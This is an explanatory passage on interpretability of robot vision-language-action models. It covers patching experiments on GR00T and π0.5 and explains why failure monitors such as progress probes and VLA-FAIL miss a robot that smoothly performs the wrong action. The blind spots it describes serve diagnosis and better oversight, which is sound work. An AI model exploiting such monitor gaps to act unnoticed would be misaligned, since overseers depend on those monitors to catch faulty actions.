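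To trace the effect inside the action expert, the researchers patched the original hidden states back into selected layers during runs with the changed instruction. For a broader search they used attribution patching, which estimates the same effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{changed}}) \cdot \nabla_a \mathcal{L}$$

Here $a$ is the hidden state and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. By this estimate, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as using a synonym.

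The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual patching in GR00T, but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. The map of where π0.5 uses language is therefore unreliable wherever it is based only on the estimates.

For both models, the study compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when the new instruction called for a different movement. If "left" becomes "right", a robot that interprets the change correctly should move away from the demonstrated path, but a robot that misinterprets it might do so too. The paper states that its results show whether and where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

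### Why an alarm does not identify the cause

A progress monitor can predict failure well because many different problems delay the robot. The arm may stop making progress because glare hid the handle, the model misread the instruction, or the gripper slipped. All three could produce the same score of 0.30, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Failures are harder to detect when the robot smoothly carries out the wrong action. For example, an arm told to close the left valve might close the one on the right. A monitor may not raise an alarm, because the scene looks finished, the features are familiar and successive plans agree. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that ignores its instruction. A detector trained on failures could learn to recognise this mistake if its training data included such cases. It would then flag a mismatch between the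 instruction and the movement, but would not show whether the model had ignored the word "left" or confused the two valves in the image.

Averaging hidden states may discard the details needed to distinguish these causes. When Grant and colleagues replaced states in π0.5's action expert with reconstructions based on averages over the planned movements, the success rate fell from 90% to 3%. Progress Probes average over tokens in a different part of the model, but they too could keep enough information to estimate progress while losing the information that determines where the arm goes.

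To find out which input had no effect on the arm's movement, researchers would have to rerun the task from the same starting position. They could change "left" to "right" while keeping the image fixed, then move the valves while keeping the instruction fixed. If the arm still closes the left valve after the first change but adjusts to the valves' new positions after the second, its movement depended on the image, not the word.
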